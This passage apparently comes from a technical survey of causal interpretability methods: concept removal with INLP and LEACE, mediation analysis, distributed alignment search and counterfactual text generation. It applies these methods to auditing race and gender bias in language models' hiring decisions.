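### Amnesic probing on BERT

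They studied six properties of words: grammatical relation to another word, part of speech in 45 fine categories, part of speech in 12 broad categories, type of named entity (such as a person or place), whether the word starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. They removed each property from BERT's last layer with INLP and had the model predict words that were visible in the text. Before removal, BERT got about 94% of them right. The last three columns of the table give its accuracy after removal, in percent.

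| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | After removal | After deleting random directions | After returning the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
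| Phrase end | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Deleting phrase boundaries did not harm the model's predictions, but deleting grammatical relations ruined them, even though a probe found grammatical relations less accurately. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word accuracy was only 0.085, but six properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

Elazar and colleagues included two controls. In one, they deleted as many random directions as INLP had, because deleting any directions from a hidden state might damage it. For broad parts of speech, this lowered BERT's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, compared with 32 for INLP. The control is much less informative for grammatical relations, because both procedures deleted nearly every dimension and so left little information in the hidden state.

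The second control tests whether INLP removed more than the property. The researchers attached 32 numbers identifying the word's label to each altered hidden state, then retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for four properties and almost fully for fine-grained parts of speech. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, so INLP must have deleted other useful information. Even a full recovery is limited evidence that INLP removed only the property, because the retrained output layer may rely on the labels more than the original did. Adding the labels to unaltered hidden states also raised accuracy, by 3 to 4 points.

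When the researchers blanked out words and removed information about broad parts of speech from BERT's hidden states, BERT began to predict content words in place of function words, such as "rotate" for "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before removal and 3,982 times afterward. General damage could lower accuracy, but this confusion is what one would expect from a model that had lost information about parts of speech.

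### Removal can damage a model that ignores the concept

Kumar and colleagues argue that accuracy can drop even if the model never used the concept. As in the earlier example of gender and experience, INLP's probe may rely partly on a correlated feature, and deleting the probe's direction then damages that feature. If the task depends on that feature, accuracy falls.

The proof assumes a fixed encoder and separate features for the task and the concept, which makes probing easier than it would be in a real model. It also requires the task features to separate the groups among the examples nearest the probe's boundary. Real classifiers may not meet this condition, so the researchers also tested the argument experimentally.

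They started with classifiers that had no reason to use the concept. One predicted whether a sentence contradicted another. In the standard data for this task, contradictions often contain negation words such as "never", so they trained it only on examples without such words. They then fitted INLP to remove negation, using data in which negation and contradiction coincided to varying degrees.

Removing negation should have made no difference if the classifier ignored it. But repeated rounds of INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing unless the two labels were uncorrelated. In two similar experiments on tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

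The collapse depended on the data used to fit INLP, even though the classifier was the same each time. A classifier trained without negation words might still respond to them by accident, but that would not explain why the data mattered.

The researchers checked this with text edits on an artificial task. The classifier had to detect number words such as "seven", and the concept was sentence length, which they could change by adding or deleting the filler word "pad". They fitted INLP to data in which length and the correct answer agreed 80% of the time. After about seven rounds, when accuracy began to drop, changing the length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. This was more than before removal, so INLP had made the classifier more dependent on length. After further rounds, the classifier was only guessing.

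Elazar and colleagues' controls would not reliably catch this error. Removing a few random directions would leave the task features mostly intact, so INLP would appear to have removed something specific and important. Giving the concept labels back and retraining the output layer could mislead too. If the concept agrees with the correct answer 80% of the time, the retrained layer can reach 80% accuracy from those labels alone, even if the original classifier ignored the concept.

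Nor is the problem limited to INLP. LEACE changed the scores of the gender-blind model in the earlier example with experience, and Kumar and colleagues found that adversarial training could make a classifier start using a concept it had previously ignored. They measured this with a spuriousness score, which looks at examples where the usual correlation between concept and task breaks down:

spuriousness = | 1 − accuracy of the tested classifier / accuracy of a classifier that ignores the concept |

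If the tested classifier gets 60% of these examples right and the other gets 80%, the score is 0.25.

### Repeating the BERT experiment with LEACE

More precise methods can at least reduce the damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment for the three grammatical properties with the largest effects. For each category, mean projection deletes the direction from the average of all other words to the average of that category. Mean projection and LEACE needed 12 to 45 directions, compared with 240 to 779 for INLP. The table shows BERT's accuracy on visible words, which was again 94.1% before removal.

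| Property | INLP | Random directions, as many as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE | Random directions, as many as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

INLP failed the random-direction control for two of the three properties, while the newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, passed it for all three. Returning the labels brought accuracy to at least 96.5% with either newer method, but only to 87.1% after INLP removed grammatical relations.

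The results therefore still support the conclusion that these properties matter to BERT, but the estimates of how much they matter change greatly. Removing grammatical relations caused a drop of 85 percentage points with INLP and 7 with LEACE. Probes did about as well as guessing after either method, so most of the drop with INLP probably came from damage to other information.

The random control was also less fair to INLP than it seems. In the version with blanked-out words, deleting 738 directions with INLP reduced the number of independent dimensions in the data by only 425, which suggests that many of the directions overlapped. Random directions rarely overlap, so the control probably deleted more. The average cosine similarity between the changed and original hidden states (1 means the same direction) was 0.50 after INLP but 0.19 after random deletion. A better control would match the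 size of the change rather than the number of directions.

Passing these controls doesn't rule out the error Kumar and colleagues described. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested whether removal did more harm than random changes, but they didn't test whether removal would also affect a model that ignored grammar.

### How complete and selective is removal?

An auditor can also examine the altered hidden states directly. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured the completeness and selectivity of interventions. Completeness is the extent to which an intervention changes the encoding of the target concept as intended, and selectivity is the extent to which it leaves other properties unchanged.

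They used sentences such as "The boy with the keys [blank] the door", where BERT must choose between "locks" and "lock". The target was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the property to preserve was the number of the other noun ("keys"). They trained separate validation probes for the two properties on sentences not used to fit the intervention, selected so that the properties were uncorrelated. For a concept with *k* possible values:

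completeness of removal = 1 − *k*/(*k* − 1) × distance between the probe's probabilities and equal probabilities

selectivity = 1 − distance between the other probe's probabilities before and after / the largest possible distance

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.83 after removal, the distance from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.33 and completeness is 0.34. If the probabilities for "keys" go from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.7), the distance is 0.2 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 0.78.

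These are close to INLP's actual scores at BERT's last layer. The table also includes RLACE, another linear removal method, and two methods that flip the subject's number, AlterRep and FGSM. FGSM nudges the hidden state until a small neural network predicts the other value. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
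|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (removal) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (removal) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (flip) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (flip) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

No method was reliable at every layer. FGSM and similar methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. The two removal methods came last at nearly every layer. Under most settings, AlterRep also made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time.

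Canby and colleagues conclude that removal may not be an effective way to test what a model uses, but their completeness score may underrate removal. If a probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.83 whether the subject is singular or plural, it has learned nothing about the subject, yet completeness is still only 0.34. The researchers also point out that no English sentence has a subject without number, so the probes were not trained on hidden states like those that removal produces. Training new probes on the altered states would show more directly whether the information is still there.

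Flipping also works better in some models than in others. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to two more recent models, Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. On similar sentences from Wikipedia, AlterRep was about equally complete in both, but its selectivity was 0.65 in Llama and 0.32 in Pythia. On one set of constructed sentences, its completeness was 0.95 in Llama and 0.50 in Pythia. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method validated on one model will work on another.

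Their own method, HDMI, does not use a probe. It changes the hidden state in the direction that most raises the score of the desired next word, such as "are", relative to the original word, "is". It was more reliable than AlterRep on most tasks, and it is useful for steering a model. But a change chosen for its effect on the output will affect the output whether or not the model normally uses the concept to choose that word, so HDMI's success is little evidence that it does.

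### No change does not prove that the model ignores the concept

Incomplete removal creates the opposite risk, because the output may stay the same even though the model uses the concept. The model may use a nonlinear encoding of the concept that survives removal, or infer the concept from other information. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that such inference is especially likely when the concept is correlated with the task, because keeping the information that predicts the task may also keep some that predicts the concept. The study therefore tests for leftover information with nonlinear probes and with separate linear probes for each task label.

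More thorough removal makes false negatives less likely but false positives more likely, because it usually deletes more task information. For this reason, Saillenfest and Lemberger found no single best number of dimensions to keep. The trade-off may be milder in newer models. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that its nonlinear method preserved more task information on hidden states from more capable models, which keep different properties more separate.

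Removal can also target the wrong token. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied how models keep track of objects put into and taken out of boxes. Probes on the hidden states of two tokens, the object's name and the box's label, could detect that an object had been taken out of its box. The researchers deleted this signal from each token separately, one layer at a time. A successful deletion should make the model list the object as still in the box, along with the box's other contents. Only deletion at the object's name had this effect. An auditor who had tested only the box's label might have concluded that the model did not use the signal.

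Testing only one layer can mislead in the same way. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did not reduce its accuracy at predicting visible words, and Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use the boundaries in earlier layers. When they blanked out the words and tested every layer, removing the boundaries reduced accuracy most in the middle layers (5 to 7), although the loss was small for phrase starts. The last-layer result shows only that the final prediction step did not need the boundaries when the word was visible.

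### Hidden states the model never normally produces

Removing all of a concept and nothing else can still give a misleading result if it creates a hidden state unlike any the model computes from real text. Suppose the hidden state is a single number *g*, which is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the score is 71*g*². Everyone scores 71, so gender doesn't affect the score. With equal numbers of women and men, LEACE sets *g* to 0 and every score falls to 0. The drop shows only how the model responds to a value that real text never produces. Changing Maria to Martin in the text, or flipping *g* from 1 to −1, leaves the score at 71.

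Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily interventions can produce abnormal hidden states. If the normal states fill a disc of radius 1 centered at (0, 0), combining the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its center. They also found that three common techniques, including one that shifts hidden states along the difference between two group averages, produced abnormal states in real models.

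An abnormal state is harmless if its unusual features do not affect the later layers. It is a problem if it activates a part of the network that real text would not. The output may then change as the researcher predicted, but for the wrong reason, or it may look normal in the test and go wrong only in another context. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an abnormal state matters depends on the claim being made. An effect that occurs only in abnormal states would not support the claim that a hiring model normally uses gender.

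### What should an auditor check?

Before treating a change in Maria's score as evidence that the model uses gender, an auditor should check the following:

1. **The concept is gone.** Newly trained linear and nonlinear probes should fail to predict gender from the altered hidden states of CVs that were not used to fit the removal method. They should also fail among applicants with the same task label, such as the same profession.
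2. **Other information is intact.** Probes for experience, education and anything else correlated with gender should give the same answers as before. The auditor should train these probes on data where the properties are uncorrelated with gender, so that they don't use gender as a shortcut.
3. **Random changes do less.** The random changes should move the hidden states as far as removal does, and leave enough information for the model to work at all.
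4. **A model that ignores gender is unaffected.** The auditor can train such a model, confirm with text edits that it ignores gender, and apply the same removal procedure. If its scores change, she should refit the method on data in which gender is uncorrelated with the features the task needs.
5. **Returning gender restores the scores.** Failure suggests that removal deleted something else. Success is weaker evidence, particularly if it required retraining.
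6. **The altered states look normal, and flipping gives a consistent result.** The altered states should be about as close to real ones as real ones are to each other. Flipping gender should also move the score in a direction the auditor predicted beforehand.

If the score does not change, the auditor needs to repeat the removal at every token and at several layers, using both linear and nonlinear methods. She should also apply the same procedure to a model trained to use gender. If that model's scores don't change either, the test can't detect use, and she can't conclude anything from the original model's result.

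## Can a change in the text be matched to a change in the hidden states?

A text edit can only affect the output by changing the hidden states, so some change in the hidden states always matches it. Suppose an auditor runs the model on Martin's CV, saves every hidden state at one layer, and puts them into a run on Maria's CV. The remaining layers then produce Martin's score. The auditor learns nothing from this exact match, because replacing every hidden state at a layer amounts to replacing the text. The auditor learns more if replacing only a small part of the hidden states is enough to produce Martin's score.

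### Tracing an edit through one component

Mediation analysis measures how much of the effect of a text edit passes through a chosen component of the model. The method comes from causal inference, where a standard example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their recovery. The drug's total effect on recovery therefore includes a direct effect and an indirect effect through the aspirin.

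Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this method to gender bias in GPT-2. In place of aspirin, they studied neurons (single numbers in a hidden state) and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step). For example, after the prompt "The nurse said that", the probability of "he" as the next word was 0.14 times the probability of "she". Changing "nurse" to "man" raised this ratio to 13.1. They defined the effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

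They compared the original run with three others:

- **Total effect:** change "nurse" to "man" and let the whole model respond.
- **Indirect effect:** keep "nurse", but give the component the value it has when the text says "man".
- **Direct effect:** change "nurse" to "man", but hold the component at its "nurse" value.

One study of attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" treats "she" as the nurse, while "was screaming" treats her as the farmer. The text edit changed "she" to "he". In the small version of GPT-2, copying the responses of 10 of the 144 heads from the edited sentence to the original had as much effect as copying all of them.

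The direct and indirect effects add up to the total only if the component makes the same difference with the original text as with the edited one. Writing *y*(text, component) for the output, the condition is

*y*(edited, edited) − *y*(edited, original) = *y*(original, edited) − *y*(original, original)

Suppose Maria's CV scores 71 and Martin's scores 74. If the model adds the three points only when both the component and the rest of the model have Martin's values, the direct and indirect effects are both zero. If either is enough, both effects are 3 and they add up to 6. For GPT-2's attention heads, the sum of the direct and indirect effects was close to the total effect on average (a fitted line had a slope of 1.04).

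The sum of many components' indirect effects can also differ from their joint effect. For all the attention heads, the sum was within about 11% of the joint effect. For neurons in the small GPT-2, the sum was 4.0 and the joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another, but measuring effects as changes in a ratio may explain part of the gap. If ten neurons each multiply the ratio of "he" to "she" by 1.6, each has an effect of 0.6, for a sum of 6. Together they multiply the ratio by 110, an effect of 109, even though each neuron multiplies it by the same factor regardless of the others.

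### The average response to an edit

*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) measured how hidden states respond to edits of real Spanish sentences. Its algorithm changes a noun's grammatical gender or number, along with the words that must agree with it. For example, "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code") becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". A native speaker accepted 73 of 100 sampled edits.

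They ran the models on both versions of each sentence and averaged the differences between the hidden states. If this average shift captures the edit, adding it to the hidden state of an unedited sentence should give the same predictions as editing the text. They tested this on a multilingual version of RoBERTa by blanking out a word and comparing the predicted probabilities for that blank. The table shows how far these were from the predictions for the edited sentence. A distance of 0 means the predictions were identical.

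| Blanked-out word | No change | Average shift from edited pairs | Difference between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "el" | 4.85 | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| Adjective | 2.29 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| Noun | 3.75 | 1.53 | 1.74 |

The average shift reproduced much of the edit's effect. But a comparison of unedited masculine and feminine sentences (last column) did nearly as well, and slightly better for grammatical number. In BERT and RoBERTa, the average shift was almost identical to the direction that explained the most variation within the pairs, but even that direction explained only about 20% of the variation.

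The edited sentences were more useful for checking probes. Probes trained on ordinary sentences were over 90% accurate at predicting the noun's gender from a hidden state representing the whole sentence. When Amini and colleagues added edited sentences to the test data, accuracy fell to around 60%, so the probes had relied heavily on the context around the noun. Fitting INLP or LEACE to the original and edited sentences together would help keep these methods from removing this context along with gender.

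### Swapping part of a hidden state between two texts

An interchange intervention runs the network on one text, the base, but replaces part of its hidden state with the corresponding part from a run on another text, the source. The researcher starts with a simple causal model of how the network might solve its task and uses it to predict the answer after each swap. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score indicates that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and in the causal model. An auditor could test the swap directly against a text edit by using the network's answer to the edited text as the prediction instead.

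Swapping individual neurons may fail because concepts often don't line up with them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that should answer yes only when two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are both 1. It computes two neurons and answers yes if their sum is above 1.8:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

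*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

For the inputs (0, 1), the neurons *h*₁ and *h*₂ are −0.34 and 0.94, so the answer is no. For (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, so the answer is yes. The first input is stored in the combination 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂, not in *h*₁ alone. Copying the value of that combination from the second case into the first changes the neurons to 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer becomes yes. Copying only *h*₁ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too small to change the answer.

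Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such combinations automatically:

1. The researcher chooses a layer, a concept and a number of dimensions for it.
2. The search rotates the hidden states of the base and the source, swaps the chosen number of rotated dimensions, and rotates the result back.
3. The remaining layers compute an answer. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network, to make the predicted answers more likely.
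4. The researcher measures interchange accuracy on pairs that the search has not used.

A later version, Boundless DAS, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to swap.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to classify whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The search found separate subspaces for "the first two match" and "the last two match", with an interchange accuracy of 100%.

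High accuracy means less when edits rarely change the answer. Gao and colleagues' name edits changed GLM-5.1's answer in 5.9% of pairs, so a hidden-state swap that did nothing would match the edited text's answer 94% of the time. In a hiring audit, the auditor should therefore report accuracy separately for the pairs where the text edit changes the answer, or compare the changes in score.

### Training a copy in which the swap works

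Researchers can train a copy of the model to have a suitable subspace instead of searching for one. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did this for the restaurant reviews in CEBaB in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022). For BERT, they reserved 192 of the 768 numbers in one token's hidden state at layer 10 for each aspect of a review, such as service.

The copy starts with the original model's weights and trains on two tasks. In the first, it reads an unedited review and has to give the same prediction as the original model. In the second, a crowdworker has edited a review, for example by changing the service from bad to good. The copy reads the unedited review, but with its service numbers replaced by those from another review with good service, and has to match the original model's prediction for the edited review. After training, the researchers can estimate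 the effect of an edit without the edited text, by swapping in the service numbers from any review with the desired service.

They also trained a simpler version that reads the review with an extra token meaning, for example, "change the service to good". These are the errors in predicting the effects of edits on BERT, measured as in the earlier CEBaB comparison:

| Measure | Best earlier method | Copy with hidden-state swap | Copy with extra token |
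|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Size | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The copies had the advantage of training on 19,684 pairs of reviews based on human edits, which the earlier methods did not use, but the extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement. Adding the edited reviews to a regression on the aspect labels reduced its combined error only from 0.74 to 0.73. The copies also beat the earlier methods when Wu and colleagues replaced the human edits with existing reviews that had the right labels.

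The swap works because training put the information in the reserved numbers, so it doesn't show where the original model stores it. The researchers traced how individual words affected the prediction through each set of reserved numbers. In the copy, "loud" mattered most for noise, and "friendly" and "waiters" for service, although "delicious" also counted toward service. The same parts of the original model showed no such pattern. The copy predicted ratings about as well as the original (an F1 score of 0.69 against 0.70 for BERT), so a developer could deploy it instead, and the explanation would then apply to the model in use.

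### Turning an altered hidden state back into text

Researchers can also start with a change in the hidden states and look for the matching text. *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) used an encoder that represents a short biography as a single vector. The researchers altered the vector to remove or flip gender, then used a trained inversion model to turn the altered vector into text. The inversion model drafts a text, encodes it, compares the result with the altered vector and revises the draft, repeating these steps several times.

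One biography describes Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer named in a list of "Super Lawyers". Flipping the gender produced a text about "Ms. Wax", who practices in several areas, including family law, which the original doesn't mention. The encoder may associate family law with women, or the inversion model may have added it, since that model also makes changes of its own, such as altering numbers and places.

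To allow for this, Avitan and colleagues compared the texts with those the inversion model wrote from unaltered vectors. Across 7,578 biographies of men, flipping the gender made "maternal" and "domestic" more common and "prof" and "hardware" less common. It also often replaced "Dr." with "Ms.". The flip therefore changed more than the names and pronouns that a local text edit would change.

Removing gender with LEACE did not usually produce neutral texts. Readers had identified 85% of a sample of women's biographies as being about women and 11% as being about men. After removal, those figures were 26% and 66%, and only 8% were unclear. English biographies usually contain a gendered pronoun, so the inversion model probably had to produce one even when the vector no longer clearly indicated which. The altered state may have no matching text, as Toker and colleagues' objection to erasing gender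 suggests.

### Writing the same text with an altered model

A language model generates text partly at random. If an auditor alters the model's hidden states and generates a new text, she can't tell which differences come from the alteration and which from a different random draw. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, solve this by using the same randomness for both texts.

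A model gives each possible next token a score. If we add a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each score and choose the token with the highest total, we sample tokens with exactly the model's probabilities. Suppose "he" has a score of 1.0 and "she" 0.5, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 1.2 and 1.4, so the model writes "she". If a change raises the score of "he" to 1.6 and the random numbers stay the same, its total becomes 1.8 and the model writes "he". If the score rises only to 1.1, the total is 1.3 and the model still writes "she".

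For an existing text, the random numbers are unknown, so the method draws a set that would have made the original model write that text. It then runs the altered model with the same set. The result is only one possible version of what the altered model would have written, because other sets could also have produced the original text.

In one test, researchers altered GPT-2 XL's hidden states to make biographies of male professors resemble those of female professors. The original model's biography of Jonathan Fleischmann described him as an assistant professor of education in Chicago. The altered model's version placed him in a department of microbiology and immunology in San Francisco. In the biography of another professor, Ingo Holzinger, the pronoun changed from "she" to "he", the opposite of what the researchers intended.

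They also found side effects from editing facts. After they changed the model's weights to place the Louvre in Rome, its continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences differed from the originals by 10% to 15%. When the original text mentioned the Louvre in Paris, the altered model moved it to Rome only 54.6% of the time.

Some of these differences may have little to do with the concept. Once a single token changes, the model continues from a different text, and Ravfogel and colleagues point out that small differences quickly accumulate. The new department could result from one early change in wording rather than from an association between gender and microbiology. The counterfactual text also depends on the assumption of Gumbel noise, because other ways of sampling tokens can have the same probabilities but produce different counterfactuals.

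### Can a swap match for the wrong reason?

A successful swap shows that changing part of the hidden state has the predicted effect on the answer, at least for the texts tested, but that part may still not encode the intended concept. Geiger and colleagues found an example when they fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. The search found a subspace for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal", and interchange accuracy was again 100%. But this subspace split into two parts that encoded the identities of the two words, so the swaps had carried over the words themselves rather than a judgment about how they were related. Similarly, a subspace that seems to encode gender in CVs might encode first names instead.

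A search can also find a subspace that the model doesn't normally use. According to Grant and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that DAS can combine a direction that later layers ignore with a dormant direction, which affects the output but does not vary between real texts.

Suppose the hidden state is (*a*, *b*, *c*) and the score is *c* + 2*b*. A woman's CV gives (1, 0, 1) and a man's gives (−1, 0, −1). Editing Maria's CV to describe Martin lowers the score from 1 to −1, entirely through *c*. Now suppose the search finds the diagonal direction between *a* and *b*. Replacing Maria's value along that direction with Martin's produces (0, −1, 1), which also scores −1. The reverse swap matches the effect of the reverse text edit too. But neither swap changes *c*, and no real CV produces *b* = −1. The auditor would find the mistake by swapping *a* and *b* separately, since neither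 of those swaps changes the score.

More flexible searches make this problem worse. Grant and colleagues also cite a 2025 argument by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear search can match a neural network to any proposed algorithm. Such a search could compute the desired answer itself and then construct a hidden state that produces it. DAS prevents this by restricting the search to rotations, but that restriction doesn't rule out the diagonal direction. An auditor can run the same search on a network with random weights. If it also succeeds there, the match is weak evidence of what the trained model learned.

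Boundless DAS was one of the three techniques that Grant and colleagues found to produce abnormal hidden states. To make the states more normal, they added a penalty to the training that searches for the subspace. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty kept the swapped states closer to normal ones without making the swaps less accurate. They present it as a first step. The penalty would discourage the diagonal direction, which depends on a value of *b* that real text never produces. But it would not necessarily expose a subspace that encodes names instead of gender, because swapping one ordinary name for another can produce a normal hidden state.

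## What do both tests show about race and gender in hiring decisions?

Two studies from 2025 measured bias by swapping names in applications, then altered the models' hidden states and measured the bias again. The researchers wanted a way to reduce bias, but combining the tests can also show which part of a hidden state carries the effect of a name.

### A learned race subspace

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave small models invented university and job applications, and the models answered yes or no to each. An admissions profile listed a grade average, the number of clubs, the number of strong recommendation letters, and a first name typical of Asian, Black, Latino or White applicants.

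They compared the answers to each profile with a name from each of the four groups, counting yes as 1 and no as 0:

BiasScore = 100 × the average, over profiles, of the standard deviation of the four answers

A profile contributes 0 to the score if all four answers agree, 43.3 if one differs from the rest, and 50 if they split evenly. Opposite effects don't cancel, and the score also includes differences between individual names that have nothing to do with race. Google's Gemma 2B scored 13.54 on admissions, so its answer depended on the name for 27% to 31% of profiles. It admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names. Telling the model not to discriminate raised its score to 19.60.

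Nguyen and Tan then used distributed alignment search to find a 500-dimensional race subspace of the 2,048-dimensional hidden state in which swaps had the same effect as changing the name in the text. They balanced the data so that a swap with no effect would be right about half the time. Accuracy reached 85% at the last token of the prompt, at layer 10 of 18, so by that layer the model had carried information from the name to the position where it produces its answer.

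At that token, they tried two ways of removing race. With *P* for the projection onto the subspace and *h̄* for the average hidden state across applicants of all races, these are

averaging: *h′* = *h* − *P*(*h* − *h̄*)

projecting out: *h′* = *h* − *Ph*

For hiring, they learned a separate subspace at layer 12. The table gives the results for Gemma, with the overall acceptance rate in percent.

| Change to the hidden state | Admissions: BiasScore | Admissions: accepted | Hiring: BiasScore | Hiring: accepted |
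|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 55 | 8.55 | 64 |
| Average the race subspace | 5.75 | 60 | 5.31 | 67 |
| Project out the race subspace | 2.60 | 63 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Project out 500 random dimensions | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Average the whole hidden state | 11.94 | 55 | 29.30 | 41 |

In admissions, projecting out the race subspace brought the four groups' acceptance rates to between 61% and 65%, while projecting out random dimensions made the model reject every applicant. Much of the names' effect therefore depended on the learned subspace, and the model could still admit applicants without it.

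In hiring, projection made the model reject everyone, so the BiasScore of zero is meaningless. Averaging kept the acceptance rate at 67%, although it removes the same information as projection. Both give every applicant the same values within the race subspace, and their results differ only by a constant, *Ph̄*. The rejections therefore probably came from setting those values to zero, which may be far from anything a real application produces, rather than from removing information about the applicants' qualifications. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the model still chose the better-qualified applicants with averaging.

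Averaging left some bias in both tasks, so race must also affect the decision in another way. The rest of the hidden state could contain information about race, or later layers could get it again from the name in earlier tokens. Averaging the whole state in admissions left the BiasScore at 11.94, which suggests the second explanation. But this result is hard to reconcile with the drop to 5.75 from averaging only the race subspace, because averaging the whole state also averages that subspace.

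In Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B, averaging reversed the bias in hiring. The acceptance rate fell from 83% to 20% for Asian names and rose from 50% to 85% for White names, and the BiasScore rose from 26.79 to 37.84. This could happen if two encodings of race had opposite effects. Suppose the subspace adds 5 points for Asian names and the rest of the model adds 3 for White names. Asian names then lead by 2 points, but averaging the subspace removes their 5 points and puts White names ahead by 3. The subspace may also have captured race poorly, since its best swap accuracy was only a little over 70%.

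### The subspace depends on the prompt

Nguyen and Tan next replaced the name with a statement of the applicant's race. This reversed the direction of the text-edit effect, and Gemma admitted 19% of White applicants, compared with 57% of Black and 71% of Latino applicants. Projecting out the subspace learned from names raised the BiasScore from 22.32 to 28.91 and lowered the acceptance rate for White applicants to 7.5%. A stated race must therefore affect the decision partly through directions outside that subspace. Averaging the subspace reduced the score to 4.83, but averaging the whole hidden state reduced it nearly as much, to 5.05.

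The model's encodings of stated race and of race implied by names may still overlap. Intervening on a subspace learned from stated race reduced name-based bias from 12.04 to 4.41, although it also raised the acceptance rate by 12 percentage points.

The application's layout also affected the results. When the profile was a bulleted list instead of a sentence, averaging the subspace learned from sentences cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%.

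The admissions subspace seemed to work better on job applications, where averaging it at layer 11 reduced the BiasScore from 7.28 to 2.67. But projecting out random dimensions also reduced the score, to 3.95, without lowering the acceptance rate. Doing the same at layer 12 had made Gemma reject every job applicant. One random projection is therefore not a dependable control, so an auditor should run many.

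### Bias that appears with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested larger models on 111 real CVs from information technology workers. They changed the names and pronouns and asked the models whether to interview each applicant. They found almost no bias when they used a short prompt telling the models not to discriminate.

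Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared when researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and text from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With details about Meta, the average racial gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from about 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps favored Black and female applicants and remained when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

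Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found bias in the same direction across 177 occupations. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten pairs of models from before and after post-training, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold. This supports Gao and colleagues' suggestion that post-training explains the direction of the bias. But the weight models gave to qualifications also grew, by 235% to 352%, so part of the increase may be because models barely distinguish between candidates before post-training.

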